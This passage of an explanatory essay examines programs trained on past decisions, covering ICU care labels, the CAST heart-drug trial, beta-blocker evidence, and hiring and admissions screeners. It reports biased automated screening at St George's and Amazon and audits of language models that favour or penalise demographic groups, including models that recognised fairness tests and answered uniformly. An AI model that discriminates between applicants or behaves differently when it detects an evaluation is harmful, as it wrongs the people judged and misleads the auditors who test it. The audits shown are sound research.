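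Reading the clinical notes works better. Pairs of reviewers agreed on the purpose of care 95% of the time, even though the researchers had hidden the notes that discussed patients' goals. The reviewers inferred the purpose from the whole pattern of treatment, since a single procedure can serve different aims. For example, doctors sometimes drained fluid from the abdomen to relieve pain and sometimes to find the cause of shock. Reviewing notes this way is laborious, and Auriemma and colleagues suggest automating it with language processing.

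A useful label also includes a time. Among the patients with comfort-measures orders in the study by Nyambod and colleagues, the median time from admission to the order was about 11 hours, and 62% of the orders followed an earlier entry for full treatment. A single label for the whole stay would mark those hours of full treatment as comfort care.

Even a correct label for the care received does not show that the patient wanted it. In 19% of periods, the care conflicted with the patient's documented goals. A program that copied every decision labeled as comfort care would copy some of these mistakes.

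Programs that learn from survival alone can make the opposite error. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician and examined its predictions for a man with advanced lung cancer. In all five simulated courses of treatment, he was alive after 90 days, although the program could only adjust fluids and vasopressors. The man, his family and his doctors actually decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterward. Ji and colleagues note that the doctors may already have known during his intensive-care stay that comfort was the goal, while the program was still optimizing survival. Under its reward, a death in comfort care would count as a failure regardless of what the patient had chosen.

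### What a causal model still needs

A causal model tries to estimate what would have happened if doctors had treated the same patients differently. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes a method in which experts mark confounding information in clinical notes so that training can correct for it. The researchers applied it to antibiotic treatment in MIMIC-III, where severity of illness was again a confounder. They could only compare the resulting policies qualitatively, because nobody knows how a real patient would have done if treated differently.

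The same approach could use notes about comfort care, but only if they record the change of purpose. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that causal estimates from ordinary records require strong assumptions about unmeasured confounders. Although its full name includes the word "causal", HCT-RL cannot adjust directly for the purpose of care because it has no input for it.

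If a hospital acted on a flawed model, its new records could make the error harder to find. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a transplant patient with failing lungs. Doctors therefore withhold a machine that oxygenates the blood, and the patient dies. After enough such cases, a program retrained on them predicts 0%. Likewise, if a program wrongly withdrew vasopressors, the resulting deaths could seem to confirm that the patients had been beyond help.

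### Judging recorded decisions in hindsight

*RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had senior physicians judge recorded decisions instead of assuming they were correct. The researchers selected about ten half-hour windows from each of 94 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV. At least two of five physicians independently reviewed each window, knowing how the whole stay turned out. The physicians assessed the patient's condition, rated the important recorded actions, added actions the doctors should have taken, and listed "red flag" actions that would have been dangerous at that moment. The researchers dropped windows on which the physicians disagreed, leaving 930.

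Of 2,196 recorded actions, the physicians rated 72.5% as best practice, 22.4% as acceptable and 5.2% as potentially harmful. One window in ten contained at least one potentially harmful action. These figures are probably of little use for judging withdrawn treatment, because 80% of the sampled windows came from periods when at least half of the recorded events were actions. Treatment that doctors had stopped or never started would be less visible in those periods.

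Shen and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, giving them only the information available up to each window. The best system correctly judged whether a patient was improving, stable or deteriorating 46% of the time. Always answering "stable" would have been right 63% of the time but would have missed every deterioration. GPT-5.4 covered 53% of the actions the physicians recommended when it had a structured memory of the stay and could make five suggestions per window.

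Shen and colleagues also report that 47.3% of that system's suggestions matched a red flag, but this conflicts with their breakdown by disease. The rate was between 10% and 18% in five disease groups that together made up 82% of the patients. Even if every suggestion for the remaining patients had matched a red flag, the overall rate would have been about 30%. The rate was 9% on a larger set of windows, which Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled with access to the full stay.

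Hindsight labels can penalize a decision that was reasonable when the doctor made it. But they could also help distinguish the two kinds of withdrawal, because a reviewer who has read the record of the whole stay may know when the purpose of the stay changed. The instructions to reviewers would have to include the patient's goals. *RealICU* defines a recommended action as one likely to benefit the patient within an hour, and gives stabilizing physiology and preventing deterioration as examples. Under that definition, a reviewer could mark withdrawing a vasopressor as harmful even if the patient had asked for it.

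## Heart drugs that were standard practice before trials tested them

Senior physicians reviewing old records can flag a harmful treatment only if they know it is harmful. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and specialists largely agreed that the drugs saved lives. When researchers later compared two of them, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, patients on the drugs were two and a half times as likely to die.

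### Why doctors trusted the drugs

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent premature beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and many of them feel nothing. These beats were known to be linked to a fourfold higher death rate, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats better than other drugs did, and patients tolerated both well. Doctors concluded that suppressing the beats would reduce deaths, although earlier trials of such drugs had not shown this.

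The number of irregular beats was a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. It was convenient because a portable recorder can count irregular beats in a day, while a study of deaths needs thousands of patients and several years. But a surrogate is reliable only if changing it also changes the real outcome. Irregular beats might be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, and a drug that suppresses them might also trigger a fatal rhythm.

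Doctors had some evidence about survival. Patients who took a drug that suppressed their arrhythmia lived much longer than those for whom doctors could find no such drug. The physician David Rind, who trained at a hospital that specialized in arrhythmias, describes this evidence in Sensible Medicine's *Most Important*. He asked at the time whether the testing merely identified patients who would have lived longer anyway.

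Doctors prescribed the two drugs more widely than the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. According to Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the agency had approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Manufacturers promoted them heavily, with advertisements that played down the risk of worse arrhythmias. The manufacturers estimated that by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the drugs for various rhythm problems.

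### The trial and its deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987. Each patient had survived a heart attack and had frequent irregular beats with few or no symptoms. The patients first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. If a drug removed at least 80% of the irregular beats, the investigators randomly assigned the patient to keep taking it or to take a matching placebo. About 75% of recruits reached this stage.

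The investigators did not expect harm and planned a one-tailed statistical test, which looks only for a benefit. An independent safety board added a threshold for harm before the first patient enrolled. In September 1988, the board saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, but it knew the groups only as X and Y. The 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected by the end of the trial, so the board let the trial continue without asking which group was which. In April 1989, after the results had passed the threshold for harm, the board stopped the use of encainide and flecainide.

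The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |

The final count was 63 deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

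*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a similar pattern in a small trial of another antiarrhythmic drug, lorcainide. After six weeks, 2 of the 24 patients with recordings in the lorcainide group had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 in the placebo group. But 9 of the 48 patients who started lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. A surrogate measured only in survivors, as arrhythmias were here, can improve partly because a drug kills the patients with the worst hearts.

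### A cautious learner in 1986: a thought experiment

Suppose in 1986 a group of hospitals trains a program on records of 10,000 heart attack survivors with frequent irregular beats. Doctors tried encainide or flecainide on all of them, continued the drug in the 7,500 patients whose irregular beats it suppressed, and stopped it in the other 2,500. The program must learn whether to give such patients the drug long term. It scores each choice with the same simple penalty as in the invented hospital.

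Suppose also that patients on the drug die at the trial's rate of 7.7% in ten months. The patients who stopped have more badly damaged hearts, and 12% of them die. The table shows the scores under two rewards, one for suppressing irregular beats and one for survival.

| Choice | Records | Recorded deaths | Score, rewarding suppression | Score, rewarding survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the drug | 7,500 | 7.7% | 0.988 | 0.911 |
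| No drug | 2,500 | 12% | −0.020 | 0.860 |

If the reward is the surrogate, the drug scores higher than no treatment by almost the largest possible margin. The data contain many examples of both choices, so an out-of-distribution defense would flag neither. Asking experts would not help either, because they would also choose the drug. If they had written hazard rules, as clinicians later did for sepsis, they might have listed leaving frequent irregular beats untreated as a hazard.

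Rewarding survival is a better specification, but the program still chooses the drug. If the 7,500 patients had stopped taking it, about 3.0% would have died, as in the trial's placebo group. The drug therefore kills 4.7 of every 100 patients who take it, although in the records it appears to save 4.3.

The 12% figure is invented, and the result depends on it. The drug looks beneficial whenever the recorded death rate without it is above 7.7%. At a rate between 3.0% and 7.7%, the drug would look harmful, but less harmful than it is. The direction of the bias is realistic. In CAST and its successor, patients whose beats were easy to suppress had about a third fewer arrhythmic deaths than the others, even after adjustment for measured differences.

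### What random assignment adds

The difference in death rates between treated and untreated patients has two parts. Let D₁ be a group's death rate with the drug and D₀ its death rate without it. Then:

recorded difference = (D₁ of the treated − D₀ of the treated) + (D₀ of the treated − D₀ of the untreated)

The first bracket is the drug's effect on the people who took it. The second is how much the two groups would differ if nobody took the drug. In the thought experiment, the effect is 7.7 − 3.0 = 4.7 points and the difference without the drug is 3.0 − 12.0 = −9.0 points, for a total of −4.3 points.

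As in the invented hospital, more records of the same kind would shrink the penalties but not correct the answer, because both brackets would stay the same. Random assignment makes the second bracket zero on average, because the patient's condition doesn't affect who gets the drug.

Random assignment also creates records that ordinary care did not produce. In the thought experiment, every patient whose abnormal heartbeats the drug suppressed kept taking it. If the program's data included each patient's response, they would contain no responders who went without the drug. A defense that allowed only actions supported by the data would then forbid withholding the drug from responders, which was the safer choice. CAST's placebo group consisted entirely of responders who were not given the drug.

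Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the real records also gave no sign of this danger, even though earlier pharmaceutical databases covered more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs. CAST revealed it with about a quarter as many. They add that the placebo group had unusually few arrhythmic deaths, about as few as earlier trials found among heart attack survivors without irregular beats.

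Without a placebo group, the investigators could only have compared the drugs with their own forecast that 11% of untreated patients would die suddenly within three years. At a steady rate, that is about 3.2% in ten months, or 23 of the 730 patients taking the drugs. The 33 deaths and cardiac arrests on the drugs would have looked somewhat high against that forecast, but they were alarming compared with the 9 in a placebo group of the same size.

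### Harms outside the trial's comparison

A trial's designers also have to specify the outcome, the patients and the treatments to compare. CAST's investigators chose death as the outcome rather than irregular heartbeats, which revealed the harm of two drugs, but their design initially missed the harm of the third, moricizine. It looked slightly better than placebo when the safety board stopped the testing of the other two. However, every patient had taken an active drug during the initial testing period, so there was no comparison group for deaths in those first weeks.

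The investigators then redesigned the study to also randomly assign patients to moricizine or placebo for the first two weeks. DeMets and Friedman report a final count of 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo during that period.

The result also applied only to certain patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning for heart attack survivors with weakened hearts. But it argues that doctors went on to avoid flecainide in people with many other heart conditions, which CAST had not tested, and that this wider avoidance is poorly supported. If so, records from after 1989 show a new practice that also goes beyond the evidence.

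### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its workload, are a current example. Unlike encainide, they were supported by large trials from the start. Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues (2025), in *Beta-blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction*, explain that trials in the early 1980s made them standard treatment after a heart attack. Since then, reopening blocked arteries and better drugs have greatly improved patients' prospects. American guidelines issued in 2025 still gave their strongest recommendation to beta-blockers for all heart attack patients.

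The doubt concerns patients whose hearts still pump well. Doctors measure this by the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out. A value of 50% or more counts as preserved, and 40% to 49% as mildly reduced. Three recent sets of results come from trials that randomly assigned patients to a beta-blocker or to none, without a placebo. Yndigegn, Lindahl and colleagues (2024) reported the first, REDUCE-AMI, in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction and Preserved Ejection Fraction*. The hazard ratio in the table is the rate of the outcome with beta-blockers divided by the rate without them, so a value below 1 favors the drugs.

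| Trial | Countries | Patients | Ejection fraction | Main outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI (2024) | Sweden, Estonia, New Zealand | 5,020 | 50% or more | Death or heart attack | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| REBOOT (2025) | Spain, Italy | 8,438 | Over 40% | Death, heart attack or admission for heart failure | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK (2025) | Norway, Denmark | 5,574 | 40% or more | Death or major cardiovascular event | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |

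Only BETAMI-DANBLOCK, which combined two nearly identical trials, showed a clear benefit. Over 3.5 years, event rates were 14.2% with beta-blockers and 16.3% without (Chapman, 2025, *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI*). BETAMI-DANBLOCK's main outcome covered more kinds of events than those of the other two trials, and unlike REDUCE-AMI, it included patients with mildly reduced heart function.

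Kristensen and colleagues tried to remove such differences by analyzing only the patients with preserved function from these trials and a smaller Japanese one. They counted deaths, heart attacks and heart failure among these 17,801 people. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of patients assigned to beta-blockers and 8.3% of the others had one of these events, a hazard ratio of 0.97 (0.87–1.07). A separate pooled analysis found a benefit for patients with mildly reduced function, with a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.58–0.97).

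Heart function probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Even among patients with preserved function, the hazard ratio was 0.79 in the Norwegian trial and 1.09 in REBOOT. But both confidence intervals include 1, and the overall variation between trials was small enough that chance could explain much of it.

The results for women are less settled. *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, by Rossello, Dominguez-Rodriguez and colleagues, reports that women in the REBOOT trial had 30.4 events per 1,000 patient-years if assigned to beta-blockers and 21.0 if not, a hazard ratio of 1.45 (1.04–2.03). For men, the hazard ratio was 0.94 (0.79–1.13). The researchers had planned to compare the sexes but had not sized the trial for that comparison, and only 1,627 of the patients were women.

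The pooled analysis did not confirm the difference. Among its 3,693 women, the hazard ratio was 1.01 (0.82–1.24). That figure includes the REBOOT women with preserved function, who did worse on beta-blockers, so women in the other trials must on average have done slightly better on them. The REBOOT result may therefore be due to chance, though the upper end of the pooled interval is still compatible with moderate harm.

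The beta-blocker case shows that a program that learns from hospital records can also learn an outdated practice. After decades of prescriptions, the treatment is well represented in the records, and guidelines endorse it. The original trials may have been right about the patients of their time, but the records continue to support the practice after the circumstances that justified it have changed.

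### How often trials overturn common practice

Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They counted an existing practice as reversed when it proved no better than a lesser or earlier treatment. Of 1,344 articles on medical practices, 363 tested an existing one. According to HospiMedica, 146 of these (40.2%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

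Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals in more than 3,000 randomized trials. The limbic's *400 medical practices debunked* reports this as 13% of the trials. The percentage is lower partly because the total includes trials of new treatments. Cardiovascular medicine accounted for 20% of the reversals, more than any other field.

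The first review isn't evidence that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective, although Advisory Board (2013) reported it that way. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals have reason to prefer surprising results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices are useless. If researchers test 50 of the useless ones and 75 of the sound ones, 40% of the tested practices will fail, although only 10% of all practices are useless. Selection can also make the share of useless practices look too low, because a useless practice that everyone trusts may never be tested. The classification is uncertain too, since other researchers might categorize some results differently, as eLife notes.

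These reviews show that reversals are too common and too varied to treat CAST as a freak event. A designer can't use them to work out what share of the treatments in a database is useless or harmful.

### When a trial is too slow, too costly or unethical

Trials take years, and nobody can run one for every decision a program might make. Some designs make trials easier to run. The American College of Cardiology's *Randomized Evaluation of Decreased Usage of Beta-Blockers After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2024) describes REDUCE-AMI as a registry-based trial, which means it could use a system that already collected patient data. REBOOT's researchers followed patients through telephone calls, medical records and national death registries. The drawback is that patients and doctors knew who was taking beta-blockers, and in the pooled trials between 11% and 18% of patients switched groups within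 a year, which can hide a real effect.

The ethical objection to a placebo trial is strongest when experts are confident that a treatment works, because giving patients a placebo then seems to deny them something valuable. Before 1989, a cardiologist could have raised this objection to CAST, but the patients given a placebo turned out to be safer. Confidence based on a surrogate outcome, or on comparisons between different kinds of patients, is a weak reason to refuse a trial.

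Safety boards limit the harm to participants, but deciding when to stop a trial is difficult. DeMets and Friedman explain that stopping too early may leave doctors unconvinced, so they keep prescribing a harmful drug, while stopping too late exposes more participants to it. CAST's early count of 3 deaths against 19 was incomplete. Including all the deaths that had occurred by then would have made it 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the threshold for harm.

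No ethics committee should let researchers randomly assign patients to go untreated for very low blood pressure or to receive ten times the normal dose of an antibiotic. For dangers this clear, an expert's rule is enough. Trials are most valuable for common treatments with uncertain benefits, where there are plenty of patients to enroll and a hidden harm would reach many people. For every 10,000 patients like those in CAST, encainide and flecainide would have caused more than 450 extra deaths in ten months.

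## Admissions and hiring programs trained on past selections

In trials, researchers learned that the heart drugs were dangerous by comparing deaths among patients who took them with deaths among patients who didn't. Admissions and hiring records rarely allow such a comparison. They show whom the selectors chose, and a program trained on them learns to choose similar people, whether or not the selectors chose fairly or well.

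### A program that matched its selectors

In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on the written application alone. About 70% of those who reached an interview received an offer, so the first screening largely decided who could study there. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, wanted to automate this screening to save his colleagues time and make their decisions more consistent. He studied how they chose applicants and wrote a program to do the same.

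*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial, reports that Franglen kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its results correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982, the program was doing all the initial screening.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's law against racial discrimination, later investigated. According to IEEE Spectrum, it found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost three points on average.

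Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the scoring by chance. Collier (2020), in *A Racist Episode, a Necessary Reminder*, recalls passing an office in November 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked Evans to mark one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score became 37. A high score was bad, so the school would have interviewed the first version of the applicant and rejected the second. The 18-point gap equals the two penalties added together. (IEEE Spectrum describes them as points taken off, which conflicts with Collier's account of the direction, but the effect on applicants was the same.)

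Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or racial origin.

Evans had already raised the problem in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. During an internal review, staff had also noticed that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces. Franglen assured the committee that these rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The first part of his answer defended the rules as supported by the data, but they were discriminatory because they matched the records.

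### What 95% agreement could not measure

The school treated agreement with the panel as evidence that the program worked. But as Lowry and Macpherson point out, the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system, so closer agreement could mean that it reproduced that bias more faithfully.

Agreement was also too coarse a measure to detect the discrimination. Suppose the school has a fixed number of interview places, and each year the panel rejects 60 deserving applicants because of their sex or race and interviews 60 others instead. A program that ignored sex and race but otherwise matched the panel would disagree with it on 120 of 2,000 decisions, and so agree 94% of the time. If agreement means the share of identical decisions, a program that agrees with the panel 90–95% of the time could therefore be copying all of the panel's discrimination or none of it. Adjusting the fair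 program to raise its agreement would put the discrimination back, because it disagrees with the panel on nothing else.

A coverage check would not have helped either. The panel rejected most applicants, so its records presumably included many women and many people with non-European names among those rejected. Comparing St George's with other medical schools would also not have raised an alarm, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring, because it made them ask what the other schools were doing.

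The harm came to light because the law forbade selecting people by race or sex, however common the practice was, and because a test changed only those two facts about an applicant. The law was hard to enforce without the test because the form did not record race. Nobody could compare the acceptance rates of different groups, so the Commission recommended adding a question about racial origin.

### Amazon's résumé screener

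Amazon's attempt to automate recruiting is better known, but there is less public evidence about it. Almost everything known about how the system behaved comes from five people who spoke anonymously to Reuters for *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). They said Amazon began building the programs in 2014 and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon removed those effects but could not be sure that others would not appear, and it disbanded the team by early 2017.

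Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Bias may not have been the main reason Amazon dropped the tool. The same anonymous sources said it often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random.

Whether a program trained on mostly male résumés marks women down depends on what it is trained to do. If it predicts recruiters' past decisions, it can learn their preferences, as at St George's. If it measures how closely a résumé resembles those of past applicants, the word "women's" can count against someone because it is rare, even if no recruiter ever held it against anyone. That would be the same kind of error as using density to measure safety. It is unclear from the anonymous accounts which of these happened.

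### Language models that screen applicants

Language models learn from far more than one employer's files. People wrote most of the text, so one might expect the models to reproduce the discrimination found among human employers. Auditors test for this much as Collier did, by changing an applicant's name or group and keeping the qualifications the same.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of applicants for real US job postings. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced White-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. An earlier field experiment at large American companies had found a 1.6-point gap among human recruiters. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored White names, and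 nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. These results suggest a change over time, but the audit included only one model from 2023.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and stated each candidate's group explicitly. That let them include disability, which a name cannot signal. The table compares human employers in earlier field experiments with 20 models that had gone through post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model to follow instructions and meet their standards. Each figure is the difference in how often equally qualified candidates from different groups got a positive response.

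| Candidates compared | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black, compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The models' preferences came mainly from post-training rather than from imitating human text. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training and found only small effects beforehand. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. In the one model family whose training data are fully public, the safety examples discussed disability less than race or gender, and examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 40% less common for disability than for race. Data from one family cannot establish the cause, but the pattern is consistent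 with a specification that overcorrected for the groups it emphasized and neglected disabled people.

Two further audits reached different results on whether current models favor any group. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details to the task, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favor of Black and female candidates. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but failed in these. Karvonen and Marks therefore propose editing the parts of the model's internal calculations that correlate with race and gender.

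In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they measured.

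Vohra and Ravikiran also found that an audit can fail to measure anything. When the models were asked to rank four candidates with identical qualifications, they ranked all four equally every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. The models also identified nearly all of these tasks as fairness tests. The researchers had to vary the candidates' qualifications to get useful rankings.

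The four audits used different models, signals of identity and amounts of context, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Together they give little reason to think that current models reproduce the racial gap found among human employers. They do not give the same reassurance about disability, because the only audit that tested it found a penalty.

### The applicants nobody hired

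All of these audits test whether a program treats similar applicants alike. An employer also wants to know whether the program picks people who will do the job well, but past records show job performance only for the people the employer hired.

Suppose 100 people with an unusual background applied for a job. The company hired 5 of them, and 4 did well. For applicants with background x, the share who would do well is:

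P(good | x) = P(hired | x) × P(good | x, hired) + P(rejected | x) × P(good | x, rejected)

The first product is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The second is 0.95 times a number the company has never observed, so the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. More records from the same recruiters would not narrow the range.

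Designers have to make an assumption about how the rejected applicants would have performed. They can count every rejected applicant as a bad one, which makes the recruiters' decisions the standard of quality, much as past removals can become the standard in content moderation. Or they can train the program only on the people hired and assume that the rest would have performed similarly. That assumption fails if recruiters relied on something the files omit. Perhaps the five had outstanding references, and most of the other 95 would have done worse.

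A third approach uses current employees as the standard for applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics did this. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already in the role from those of random people in its database. Such a program can find applicants who resemble the current staff, but it has no examples of people the employer turned away who would have done well.

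### Interviewing people the records say little about

Pessimism makes the gap harder to close, because a pessimistic employer will rarely interview applicants unlike those in its records and so will still have few records of them. Economists have studied the opposite rule, which raises an applicant's score when there are few similar records. The table applies both rules to an invented employer. The pessimistic rule subtracts the same simple penalty used for the invented hospital, and the opposite rule adds it.

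| | Familiar background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Past interviews | 400 | 16 |
| Share of interviews that led to a hire | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Amount subtracted or added | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Score with the amount subtracted | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| Score with the amount added | 0.45 | 0.625 |

The recorded hire rates are close, but the pessimistic rule ranks the unusual background far behind, while the optimistic rule, known as an upper confidence bound, ranks it first. The optimistic rule's bonus for uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, and after 100 interviews it is only 0.10. If the hire rate in those interviews is 0.30, the unusual background's score falls to 0.40, below the familiar background's 0.45, and the employer goes back to favoring familiar applicants. If the hire rate is 0.50, even the pessimistic rule would now rank the unusual background first, with a score of 0.40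 against 0.35.

Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this idea in *Hiring as Exploration*, first circulated in 2020. They used 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a large American company to simulate three programs that chose whom to interview. Two were standard programs that picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, and one of these kept learning from new outcomes. The third added a bonus for applicants whose chances were more uncertain. The researchers trained all three on the 48,719 applications made in 2016 and 2017, then compared their choices on the later ones.

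About 10% of the people the company's recruiters chose to interview were Black or Hispanic. The standard programs would have cut that share to about 5% or less, while the program with the bonus would have raised it to nearly a quarter. Both kinds of program would also have selected people more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. The company therefore did not face a simple trade-off between quality and diversity. Some of the applicants its recruiters passed over were promising, but a program that relied only on its current predictions had little chance of finding them.

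The study was still limited by missing data. The simulated programs could learn only from people the company had interviewed, so the researchers had to estimate how the others would have done. One of their methods relied on some screeners being more lenient than others, which meant that similar applicants could be interviewed or rejected depending on the screener. Their main measure of quality was whether the company hired the person, which is also a human decision, so if interviewers undervalued a group, the programs would learn to do the same.

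Restricting the program to choices well supported by the data would have prevented many of the interviews that improved it. The case for exploration is strong here because an unsuccessful interview wastes only a few hours. The same reasoning would not justify giving sepsis patients unfamiliar doses. Exploration also needs legal limits, since an exploration bonus that depended on an applicant's race could be unlawful discrimination.

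### When a whole trade falls short

Long before anyone trained a program on common practice, courts had to decide whether following it was good enough. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia toward New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter. The two tugs had no working radio receivers, and their owner argued that most tugs did not carry them.

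In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of the tugs, a federal appeals court held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that courts must make the final judgment, because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Typical tugs sailed without radios, so a program trained on their logs would have learned to do the same.

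Hand later proposed a test that does not mention custom at all. Under *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a receiver costs $300 a year and lowers the yearly chance of losing a $50,000 cargo by one percentage point. It prevents an expected loss of $500 a year, so the owner should buy it, even if no other tug has one. The test depends on someone knowing the probability and size of the loss. Nobody knew how many deaths the heart drugs caused until the trial.

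American courts have usually made an exception for medicine and let professional custom define the standard of care. A doctor who prescribed encainide in 1986 could probably have relied on that exception. But in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State cited Hand's reasoning and held eye doctors liable for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young.

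### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Under American employment law, too, custom alone does not make a practice acceptable. Until 1965, the Duke Power Company in North Carolina openly confined its Black employees to its lowest-paid department. It then required a high school diploma or passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of White men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired without diplomas were doing their jobs satisfactorily.

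In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that job requirements that disproportionately exclude one group are illegal, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless the employer can show that they relate to the job. Congress wrote this principle, called disparate impact, into law in 1991. Applicants must first show that a particular practice disproportionately excludes one group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if the employer refuses to adopt an equally good alternative that excludes fewer people.

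The usual first check is the four-fifths rule, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If an employer selects 30% of one group and 20% of another, the ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, which is below 0.8, so the practice calls for scrutiny. In applying this standard, Bommasani and colleagues also require that the difference be unlikely to be due to chance. A gap between 30% and 20% would not meet the usual statistical threshold with 100 applicants in each group, but it would with 200 in each.

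The result under the rule does not depend on how other employers select people or whether the program matches past decisions. If every company in an industry had a ratio of 0.67, they would all fail.

### What the ratio misses

Whether a hiring program passes the four-fifths rule for adverse impact depends on which decisions are counted together. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Across all of them, the programs recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the rule's threshold of 0.80. But under the law, each job is tested separately. When the researchers did this, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The games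 pymetrics used for screening did not ask about race, and the company had tried to remove bias from every model.

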